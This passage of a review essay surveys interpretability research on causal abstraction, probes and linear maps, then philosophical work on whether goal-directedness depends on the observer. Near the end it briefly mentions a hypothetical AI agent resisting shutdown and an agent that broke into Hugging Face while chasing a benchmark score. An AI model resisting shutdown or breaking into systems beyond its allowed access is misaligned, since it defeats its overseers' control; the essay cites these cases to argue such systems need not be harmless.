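Limiting the map prevents it from memorising every answer, but more than one explanation may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search through the possible explanations systematically. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or. An algorithm can compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

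Méloux and colleagues matched the steps directly to groups of neurons, without recoding the activations first. They tried only two algorithms but found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. Exact agreement under swaps therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that an exact match under interventions does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

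They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches under swaps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

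These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two overlapping groups of neurons counts as two explanations, though trivial changes such as swapping the labels 0 and 1 don't count. The networks were also tiny and had more capacity than they needed. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large language models might be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

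Some of the candidate explanations that Méloux and colleagues tried failed, so a successful match still rules something out. This makes the problem less serious than it would be if every explanation fit. They add that the number of explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a model from producing a certain output can use any explanation that correctly predicts which change will work. But someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer can't accept two incompatible explanations. Choosing the simplest doesn't solve this, because several may be equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one extra neuron.

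### Apparent features in untrained networks

Like translation maps, sparse autoencoders can find structure in untrained networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept, such as a city or a type of error in computer code. To check this automatically, they show a language model some passages that activate a feature, ask it to describe what the passages have in common, and test whether the description predicts which other words activate the feature.

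In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. In many cases, automatically generated descriptions predicted the activations of features in the random models about as well as in the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

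The cause is probably different from the one in Sutter's proof. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random values every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing. This suggests that the descriptions had picked up real patterns, at least some of which came from the text and were preserved by the random weights. Heap and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that random networks may create such patterns themselves.

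In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Most features in random models responded to only one or a few words, regardless of layer. The usual scores did not capture this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing trained models with random ones.

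*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analysis of the scans found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper warns that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can similarly produce plausible explanations of random networks, and it proposes testing every explanation against a meaningful alternative. By that standard, 80% accuracy on the equality task would be weak evidence that a trained network runs the proposed algorithm, because a sufficiently flexible map can reach the same accuracy with an untrained network.

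## The case that interpretability survives with restricted maps and new test cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that, if we allow every translation map, a network implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs. They leave the definition of implementation as it is and argue that a claim about implementation can be true without explaining much. In their view, an explanation is good if it helps us predict what a network will do in new circumstances.

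### True matches that explain little

One of their examples is a circuit for the equality task. One part compares the left pair, but nothing uses the result. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four items, and no part compares the right pair. An observer can still recover the missing comparison, because the right pair is equal exactly when the left result and the final answer agree. After this recoding, the circuit perfectly matches the algorithm that compares both pairs. But the matching interventions are strange, because to make the circuit act as if the left pair differed, the observer must change the left result and also replace the formula that produces the final answer.

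Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation, because an observer can use the match to control the circuit one variable at a time. But they doubt that the match explains how the circuit solves the task. They find it hard to see what more we could demand if we wanted to understand only one fixed system on a fixed list of inputs. But we usually see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know about the rest, including what it will do after further training.

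Suppose a child can do the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she does it by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was using a narrower method. A contrived map built from a list of inputs can't be used to make such a prediction, because it has no entries for other inputs. Putnam's labels for the rock have the same limitation.

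The emphasis on prediction also lets us describe some of a network's behavior as mistaken. Suppose a network solves the equality task except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still explain more, since it lets us say that the network misrepresents this pair.

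The drawback of this approach is that the answer to "which algorithm does the network run?" depends on what we want to predict. Geiger and colleagues accept that good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. Two incompatible explanations might also predict equally well, and then we couldn't use the criterion to choose between them.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

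The main evidence that matched variables help with prediction comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. (Icard co-wrote both papers.) The researchers tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly, without checking its answer. The model's five tasks involved completing sentences with names, checking prices, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction.

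In the price task, the model answers questions such as whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $9. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both are true. Huang and colleagues used linear maps and ordinary prompts to locate the results of these two checks in the model. They then changed the dollar sign to a lira sign, which shouldn't affect a model that uses the algorithm. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

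To predict whether the model is right about an item that costs 7 lira, they copy the model's value for "above the lower limit" from that question into a dollar question that the model answers correctly. Suppose the dollar item costs $3, which is below the $5 lower limit, so the correct answer is "no". If the model has computed that 7 lira is above the lower limit, the copied value should change the answer to "yes". They repeat this with several dollar questions. The more often the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the more confident they are that the model's original answer about the lira price is correct.

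They compared this method with two others. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other is a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | New currency |
|---|---|---|
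| Model's own confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Swaps of the algorithm's variables | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary prompts, but much of what it had learned stopped being useful when the currency changed. The variables the model uses to reach its answer remained informative. However, this result depends on how the researchers score the swaps. A version that scores only the first few output tokens, and not whether they mean "yes" or "no", fell to 0.62.

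Huang and colleagues tested ten such changes, including typos, rephrased questions and other languages, across the five tasks. Swapping variables gave the best predictions for eight of the changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the task with names, swapping variables scored 0.997 after a change of language, while using the model's confidence scored 0.77. But confidence predicted better when they lengthened the prompts in the instruction task (0.93 against 0.86), and slightly better on ordinary exam questions. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, not how it answers questions on law or algebra.

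These results show that a match found with a linear map can tell us something about inputs that weren't used to find it. They don't show that a contrived map would have done worse, because Huang and colleagues compared variables the model uses against other features of its activations, not linear maps against unrestricted ones. The researchers also didn't retrain the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether good matches predict the effects of further training.

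The experiment shows why interchange intervention accuracy isn't enough. Higher accuracy generally went with better predictions, but some variables in early layers had very high accuracy and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest that if two locations in a network match a variable equally well, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

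### Allowing only linear maps

The proof that any network matches any algorithm needs a map that can encode a separate answer for each swap. Linear maps, such as rotations, are too constrained to do this. For example, if one input's activations lie halfway between those of two others, a linear map keeps them halfway between.

This explains why the restriction blocks the proof, but not why a network should store information linearly. One reason is that the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information stored that way. Experiments also provide evidence of linear storage. In earlier work on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons directly, but could after applying a rotation. Other researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax in language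 models. However, Geiger and colleagues point out that all of this work assumes that any variables present are linear.

The clearest counterexample is in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), by Csordás, Potts and colleagues, again including Geiger. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorise a list of symbols and repeat it. Some of the networks recorded a symbol's position in the size of a signal rather than its direction.

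Suppose a network has to remember the sequence A, B, A. It gives each letter its own direction and stores the first letter at size 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The result is 1.01 in the A direction and 0.1 in the B direction. Both As lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them. A non-linear function can still recover the 1 and the 0.01 from 1.01. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because each position is a layer of a different size.

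Networks with 48 or 64 units learned only onions. Those with 128 units or more stored each position in its own linear space, although their behaviour was also compatible with onions. This suggests networks may use onions when they have too little room. Large language models have far more room but also far more to store, so it isn't obvious which of these networks they resemble.

A network that plays the board game Othello shows how hard it can be to establish that a representation is non-linear. Researchers first concluded that it stored the board non-linearly because they had looked for the wrong variable, namely whether each piece was black or white. Others later found a linear representation by looking for whether each piece belonged to the player whose turn it was.

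A linear map can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the digit that a language model carries between columns in arithmetic. The researchers trained a rotation on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested it on 64 new pairs. Swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer for one of the 64 pairs in one version of the model and for eight in another. This failure shows that the restricted test isn't trivial. But as with any failed match, the search may have missed a map that works, and the model may also store the carry non-linearly.

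Geiger and colleagues don't include linearity in their definition. They expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and perhaps between tasks. A good restriction would favour variables that the system can use on new inputs, and allowing only linear maps is a reasonable first guess at how to pick those variables out.

### How powerful a probe may be

Researchers in the dispute over probes had already looked for a principled limit. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, and rejects the comparison to a thermometer, which only reads what is there.

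Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The real task might be to label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In the control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps throughout, so "cat" might always be a verb and "run" always an adjective. Because the labels are random, a language model wouldn't have learned to represent them, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

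This supports using simple probes without assuming that all information is linear. It also shows that making a probe linear isn't a sufficient safeguard. On a layer with 4,096 activations, a linear probe can usually fit any labels for about 4,000 words, so its success isn't meaningful without many more examples.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads information out of a model by prompting it, and this method scored about 94% on parts of speech but also 74% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method tested, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. A model's activations normally reveal which word it has read, and knowing the word is enough to look up its random label.

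Researchers still use control tasks, but now often design them to test a specific suspicion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other on the scale used for the price task, so position can't be the whole explanation.

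### When every intervention matches but the cause is wrong

Controls of this kind can't show which of two possible causes is the real one if the two always vary together. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a causal model with two inputs that are always equal. Only one of them affects the output, but an explanation that names the other as the cause still counts as a valid causal abstraction.

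Suppose a bar joins two light switches, so they are always both up or both down. The left switch controls a relay, which controls a lamp, and the right switch isn't wired to anything. Someone proposes that the right switch controls the relay. If we hold the relay open, the lamp goes dark, as the proposal predicts. If we copy the relay's state from a run with the switches up into a run with the switches down, the lamp again behaves as predicted. We can discover the mistake only by removing the bar and setting one switch up and the other down.

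One commenter replied that every causal explanation depends on assumptions about the inputs. Whatever inputs we test, we can describe another system that behaves the same on all of them but differently on the next one. The post's author agreed, and said that interpretability researchers should work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. But the author's main complaint was that the explanation gets the mechanism wrong even while the two inputs remain equal.

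Another commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because networks often learn shortcuts that work in nearly every case. The commenter thought the explanation should state its condition, which here is that the inputs are equal. The author replied that stating the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation good.

The author seems right about this, since the right switch has no effect on the lamp with or without the bar. The example is also a problem for the view that good explanations are those that predict well, because both explanations of the lamp predict perfectly until someone separates the switches. With a neural network, researchers can usually choose unequal inputs and find out which explanation is right, as Huang and colleagues did when they separated prices from the dollar sign. But it is hard to know which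 of the many regularities in a model's training data to break.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a partial way to find the conditions the second commenter asked for. It connects two inputs if swapping a variable's value between them works in both directions, then looks for groups in which almost all the inputs are connected to each other. This separates the inputs an explanation works for from those it doesn't. The method can't reveal a mistake like the one about the switches unless the researchers include inputs that distinguish the two causes.

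### Better tests and proofs of uniqueness

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for finding out which tests can detect a bad explanation. It contains ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s computer chip and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers wrote a correct explanation and several broken ones, then tried more than 30 measures of how well an explanation fits.

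Only measures based on interventions reliably separated good explanations from bad ones. But interchange intervention accuracy caught just two of six errors that the researchers designed to be hard to detect. It checks only the final output, so it can miss mistakes about the intermediate steps.

They propose a measure called the causal abstraction error, which averages the disagreement between system and explanation over many interventions. Some of these interventions change parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. For example, if someone claims that a calculator's clock has no effect on its sums, the test scrambles the clock and checks the sums. The measure detected all six errors and usually needed about 30 interventions. Detecting an explanation that is wrong for only one input in a hundred would take a few hundred interventions, however large the system is.

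Méloux and colleagues say that their measure does not by itself prevent contrived maps, because it evaluates a map that someone has already supplied. The measure does require each part of the system to belong to at most one variable in the explanation. If applied directly to neurons, this requirement would exclude the map in the proof about neural networks, because that map mixes the whole layer. But it would also exclude the rotation that revealed the algorithm for the equality task.

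*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with random networks, which can also include partially trained ones. If the real network scores higher than all 20 altered ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21. Such tests take little compute because researchers don't have to retrain the network. But according to the paper, they are a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all pass.

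The paper gives two reasons why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to choose between them, and restricting the kinds of explanation we consider helps. In other cases, a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart. If several explanations remain, the paper argues that researchers should report all of them. It leaves open which combinations of tests and restrictions guarantee a single explanation.

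Some recent proofs provide such guarantees in special cases. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar prove in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) that an existing algorithm can recover a high-level causal model from data, without anyone proposing the model first. The proof assumes that many of the system's parts do similar jobs, as genes in a cell often do. But a method guaranteed to find a unique feature can still find one that the network doesn't use, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

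*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* considers correct explanations in which each variable corresponds to its own block of numbers. It proves that we can recode each block however we like, even non-linearly, and move its numbers to new positions, without damaging any explanation built on those blocks. Any recoding that mixes different blocks together will damage at least one such explanation. This suggests that mixing separate parts matters more than non-linearity, which fits Chalmers's requirement that each part of a computation have its own physical region. However, the theorem assumes we already have the blocks and a correct explanation, and the paper leaves finding them to future work.

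*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation between a system and its explanation. Interventions on the two must have matching effects, and each mechanism in the explanation must also correspond to particular mechanisms in the system. This could address the complaint about explanations that get the mechanism wrong, but Lorenz and Tull don't yet know how often real cases meet the requirement.

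Another approach is to test whether two networks use the same method without explaining what that method is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make many variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. If the two networks use the same method, one network's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

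They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On a scale where 1 means two networks are indistinguishable on the test, pairs that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The test therefore detected differences in method between networks that gave nearly the same answers.

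The test also gave plausible results for language models. When the task was to complete sentences with names, models from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, and models from different families scored 0.13. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. But the test measures resemblance with linear maps, so two networks that store the same variables in different non-linear ways might appear to use different methods.

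## The case that goal-directedness depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues argue that any judgement about a system's agency, meaning its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, is relative to a frame, which is a set of choices the observer makes before judging. Two engineers can agree on every wire in a thermostat, and on the algorithm it runs, but still disagree about whether it has a goal. On this view, studying the thermostat more closely would not settle their disagreement.

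### Four conditions and four choices

The argument starts from a definition that the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues developed in 2009. Under it, a system is an agent only if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is often unclear. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can be part of the person or part of her surroundings, depending on how she uses it. Similarly, when an AI agent processes its observations with a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers. This choice can change which policy is best for the agent.

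To decide where an action comes from, an observer must also choose what to model. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball hasn't done anything. We need a causal model to make this distinction precise, and Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that whether their method detects an agent depends on which variables the model includes. If the model includes only a thermostat and a heater, the thermostat seems to be the source of the heating. If we add the person who sets the dial, the heating may seem to start with her.

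We can say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of outputting 20 degrees. To dismiss this goal, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Dennett's principle is that talk of goals must be useful, but the thermostat's behaviour doesn't require us to adopt this principle.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so it adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts, because it always follows the same rule.

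These choices also affect each other. The broken thermostat never responds to anything, so by itself it can't count as adaptive. But suppose it sends the number 20 to a boiler with its own temperature sensor. If we draw the boundary around both devices, the system counts as adaptive, because it burns more gas on cold days and keeps the room at 20 degrees, just as it would with a working thermostat set to 20.

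Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. Their claims are also weaker than they may first appear. For example, they claim only that in some cases the source of an action differs between two plausible models. The bird may still be the source of its flapping in every plausible model. The argument shows that observers have to make choices, but not that every verdict depends on those choices.

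### Goals and beliefs for any policy

The closest work to a proof that goal-directedness depends on the observer comes from a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies when a system behaves as if it were an agent and leaves open whether it is one. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), Simon McGregor criticised Barandiaran's definition of agency in 2016 as difficult to formalise, and proposed describing systems from the outside using Dennett's intentional stance.

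McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume that an observer knows a system's whole policy, including the probabilities of any random actions. The observer then imagines a world for the system to act in, called a teleo-environment. At each step, this world receives an action, returns a sensor value, and produces either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. If *P*(π, ε) is the probability that policy π achieves this in world ε, then π is optimal for ε if

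*P*(π, ε) ≥ *P*(π′, ε) for every policy π′.

When this condition holds, the observer can consistently say that the system believes it is in world ε and wants success there. The definition doesn't refer to the real world, so the beliefs can be completely wrong.

Every system's policy is optimal in at least one world. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines a "doom environment" in which success never happens, whatever the system does. Every policy has a success probability of zero there, so every policy is optimal, just as every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. We can therefore interpret a rock, a thermostat or a chess program as believing that it is doomed.

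A more demanding observer might look for a world in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a world exists for every deterministic system, meaning one that never acts at random, and for no others. For the broken thermostat, one such world has a 75% chance of success at each step but turns into the doom environment as soon as the thermostat outputs anything except 20. A thermostat that always outputs 20 eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that outputs 19 at the third step gets only three chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

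A thermostat that tosses a coin once and then always outputs either 19 or 20 shows why random systems don't qualify. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for the two fixed outputs, so at least one fixed output is at least as likely to succeed as the coin toss.

The theorem therefore puts the broken thermostat in the same category as a deterministic chess program, and puts anything that behaves randomly in a different one, so it is useless as a test of agency. McGregor and colleagues call it a kind of "no-go theorem", because one might have hoped that an observer could identify agents by some special way they behave.

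The construction resembles the repaired version of Shah's utility function, which assigns no utility after the first deviation from the policy, but here the observer invents the system's beliefs as well as its goal. We could justify almost any route Ngo's traveller took if we were free to suppose she believed in magic spells, and this framework gives observers the same freedom with every system.

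Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly over time does not help rule out attributions. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is acceptable now, an updated version will be acceptable after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, but the system must, oddly, reason as if it hadn't yet succeeded.

A woman who needs at least one letter to reach a friend would reason the same way. She has posted one, and there is a 90% chance it arrived. If it did, the post is working, but if it didn't, only a courier can get through. She should send the second letter by courier, because her choice matters only if the first was lost.

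Since a sensible update always exists, this requirement rules nothing out when we compare a system with every possible policy. It can rule something out if we compare the system only with others that have similar limitations. For example, a driver with no memory wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he stays on the motorway. His best policy is to turn off with a probability of one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This policy is uniquely optimal among drivers without memory, but a driver who can count exits does better. No attribution that explains the forgetful driver's policy also updates in the way described above.

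McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limitations might help explain why some attributions are more natural than others. They acknowledge that their framework can't yet explain this difference, and so leaves out Dennett's idea that it is much more productive to treat some systems as agents than others.

### Beliefs inside the machine

Looking inside the system might narrow the options. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign beliefs to a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its world. It specifies the world's hidden states, how actions change them, what the sensors detect, and the reward for each action. The standard solution is to update the probability of each hidden state with Bayes' rule and take the action with the highest expected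 total reward.

A machine counts as solving a POMDP if an observer can assign a set of probabilities to each of its internal states so that:

- when an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the probabilities assigned to that state are the ones Bayes' rule requires;
- in every internal state, the machine takes the best action given the probabilities assigned to it.

The first condition doesn't apply to inputs that the interpretation treats as impossible. Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for the machine and the POMDP together, which makes the interpretation part of the agent by definition.

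A simple thermostat turns its heater on when its sensor reads "cold" and off when it reads "warm". We can interpret the thermostat as believing its sensor and wanting to heat cold rooms. But we can also interpret it as believing that its sensor is wired backwards and wanting to heat warm rooms. In that case, when the sensor reads "cold", the thermostat concludes that the room is warm and turns on the heater. Both interpretations meet the conditions, because the beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct.

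Every deterministic machine with a finite number of inputs can also be interpreted as goal-directed in a contrived way. We imagine a world whose hidden states copy the machine's internal states, whose inputs to the machine arrive at random, and which rewards the machine for whatever it does in each state. The machine can then be interpreted as always knowing the hidden state and always taking the rewarded action.

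Looking inside some random machines does limit how an observer can interpret them. If a machine tosses an internal coin, the result carries no information about the world, so both results must correspond to the same beliefs. If those beliefs make one action best, the machine must take that action whichever way the coin lands. The definition is also demanding once an observer proposes a particular POMDP. For example, most machines would not solve the known problem with two hidden states that Biehl and Virgo work through. Their solution is a machine that stores the probability of the first state and switches actions when that probability reaches about 0.12.

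### Models imposed by an observer

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Researchers in artificial life have since built many devices that seem to do their jobs without any model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the claim in which an observer supplies the model, so it covers these devices too.

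The observer first chooses a "good set" of acceptable combinations of the system's state and its environment's state. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combinations that the system, once inside, never leaves. The observer can then use this group to attribute beliefs to the system. When the system is in a given state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the group.

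Suppose a room warms by one degree each minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 20 or above. If we want the room to stay between 19 and 20, the group contains two combinations, heater on at 19 and heater off at 20. We can therefore say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19. If we accept anything from 18 to 21, we can use a larger group, in which the thermostat believes the room is at 18 or 19 when the heater is on. The beliefs we attribute to the same thermostat therefore depend on the range we accept.

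According to the theorem, a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs of this kind that it updates consistently and that always imply its goal is met. Updating consistently here means ruling out states that conflict with the latest reading, though the system may also forget information.

Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its beliefs about the door never change, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues think most interesting systems lie in between, but they offer no measure of how trivial a model is.

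According to their paper, the observer has to choose where the system's boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. Once the observer has chosen a goal, the system's behavior determines whether it succeeds. If the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 20 degrees, a heater that is stuck on will fail. We can count it as a success only by choosing a different goal, such as keeping the room above 19.

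### Systems that act to keep existing

The system's survival could determine the goal, so that the observer doesn't have to choose it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set could contain all the states in which the system still exists. This alone doesn't avoid triviality, because a rock on a shelf continues to exist without doing anything, and would qualify in the same way as a doorstop. We also need to require that the system does something to maintain itself.

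This requirement has a long history in the philosophy of biology. Immanuel Kant described a living thing as both cause and effect of itself, although he doubted that mechanical laws could explain this. Modern versions refer to constraints, structures that direct a process, as blood vessels direct the flow of blood. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* gives Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's conditions for a part to have a function. The part must be a constraint that helps maintain the organisation, the organisation must help maintain the part, and the organisation must achieve closure, meaning that its constraints maintain one another.

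A heart meets these conditions because it supplies blood to the organs that keep it alive. If the heart stops, the body collapses. *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism* explains that supporters use this fact to derive what a heart ought to do. They conclude that the standard comes from the body itself and not only from someone who studies it.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) build a theory of agency on this tradition. They object that if we call something an agent whenever we can identify a state it prefers, we can't distinguish its own standards from those we impose on it. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all persist or return to some state, but only the cell makes and repairs the structures that keep it going. The thermostat corrects the temperature using a sensor and a target that someone else provided.

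On this theory, a system has a goal if it maintains itself and tends towards conditions in which it can survive. To be an agent, it must also prepare for what hasn't happened yet, using a structure that it produces and maintains. A cell that only recovered from damage would have a goal but would not be an agent. The working thermostat, the broken one and the rock have no goals of their own, so the theory is not trivial.

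### Whether survival removes the choice of frame

The theory specifies the goal but not the system's boundaries. For example, López-Díaz and Gershenson do not count a virus as autonomous by itself, because it can't regenerate everything it needs, but they accept that it can take part in agent-like processes inside a host. Whether we find self-maintenance depends on whether we examine the virus or the infected cell.

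Whether something counts as a constraint also depends on the timescale. An enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up, so over a few seconds it is a constraint. Over days, the cell breaks it down and replaces it, so on that timescale it is one of the cell's products. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that something is a constraint only relative to a process, a timescale and an organisation, and they require researchers to declare the scale they use. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) adopts a similar rule and compares systems only when the observer has made the same choices for each, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look.

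"Continuing to exist" raises a further difficulty, since living things constantly replace their parts. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) discusses an objection by the philosopher Thomas Teufel. If a whole is nothing more than its parts, a body with new cells is a different whole. The earlier body has then caused a different body to exist, which is ordinary cause and effect, not self-maintenance. Calling them the same body requires a standard of sameness that a list of parts doesn't provide.

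Cuciniello thinks the simplest version of the theory, in which an organism maintains a stable organisation, can explain goals in natural terms. But in this version all goals are physiological self-maintenance, which is too narrow. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies seems to have a goal, though not one that keeps it alive. In another version the organisation can change, so the theory can include growth and development, but Cuciniello finds this version harder to reconcile with a purely natural explanation.

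Self-maintenance therefore doesn't eliminate the frame. In Abel and colleagues' terms, it is a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Unlike many such principles, it can be tested once researchers agree on a boundary and a timescale, for example by blocking a repair process and checking whether the system restores it. But they must still decide that survival is what matters, and someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move has little reason to accept that.

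### Goals in machines

López-Díaz and Gershenson say that today's machines still depend mainly on people for repair, goals and the meaning of their symbols. They would accept a synthetic agent as having goals if it could regenerate its own constraints, had standards tied to its survival, and could anticipate future events, since they don't think that only living matter can have goals.

On this theory, a language model has no goals of its own, because people build and repair its hardware and choose what its training rewards. Even an AI agent that resisted being shut down would have no goals of its own if it relied on people for everything it runs on. But this also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A model may earn money that keeps a company in business, while the company pays to maintain the model. If the company counts as a self-maintaining organisation, the model has a function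 in it, much as a heart has in a body, though the goal of surviving is the company's.

For AI safety, however, whether a system pursues a goal may matter more than where the goal came from. A guided torpedo does not maintain itself, and people chose its target, but it still turns to follow the ship. Likewise, the agent that broke into Hugging Face was pursuing a high score on a benchmark that people had given it. A theory on which neither system has goals of its own may correctly explain what makes living things special, but it is no reason to expect either system to be harmless.

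## Tests meant to tell agents from other systems

According to the self-maintenance theory, neither a guided torpedo nor a rock has goals of its own, but a ship's crew still has a practical reason to distinguish them. Researchers have proposed several tests that don't depend on where a goal came from. Each test rules out some contrived goals and requires the observer to choose something before applying it.

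### Agents against devices

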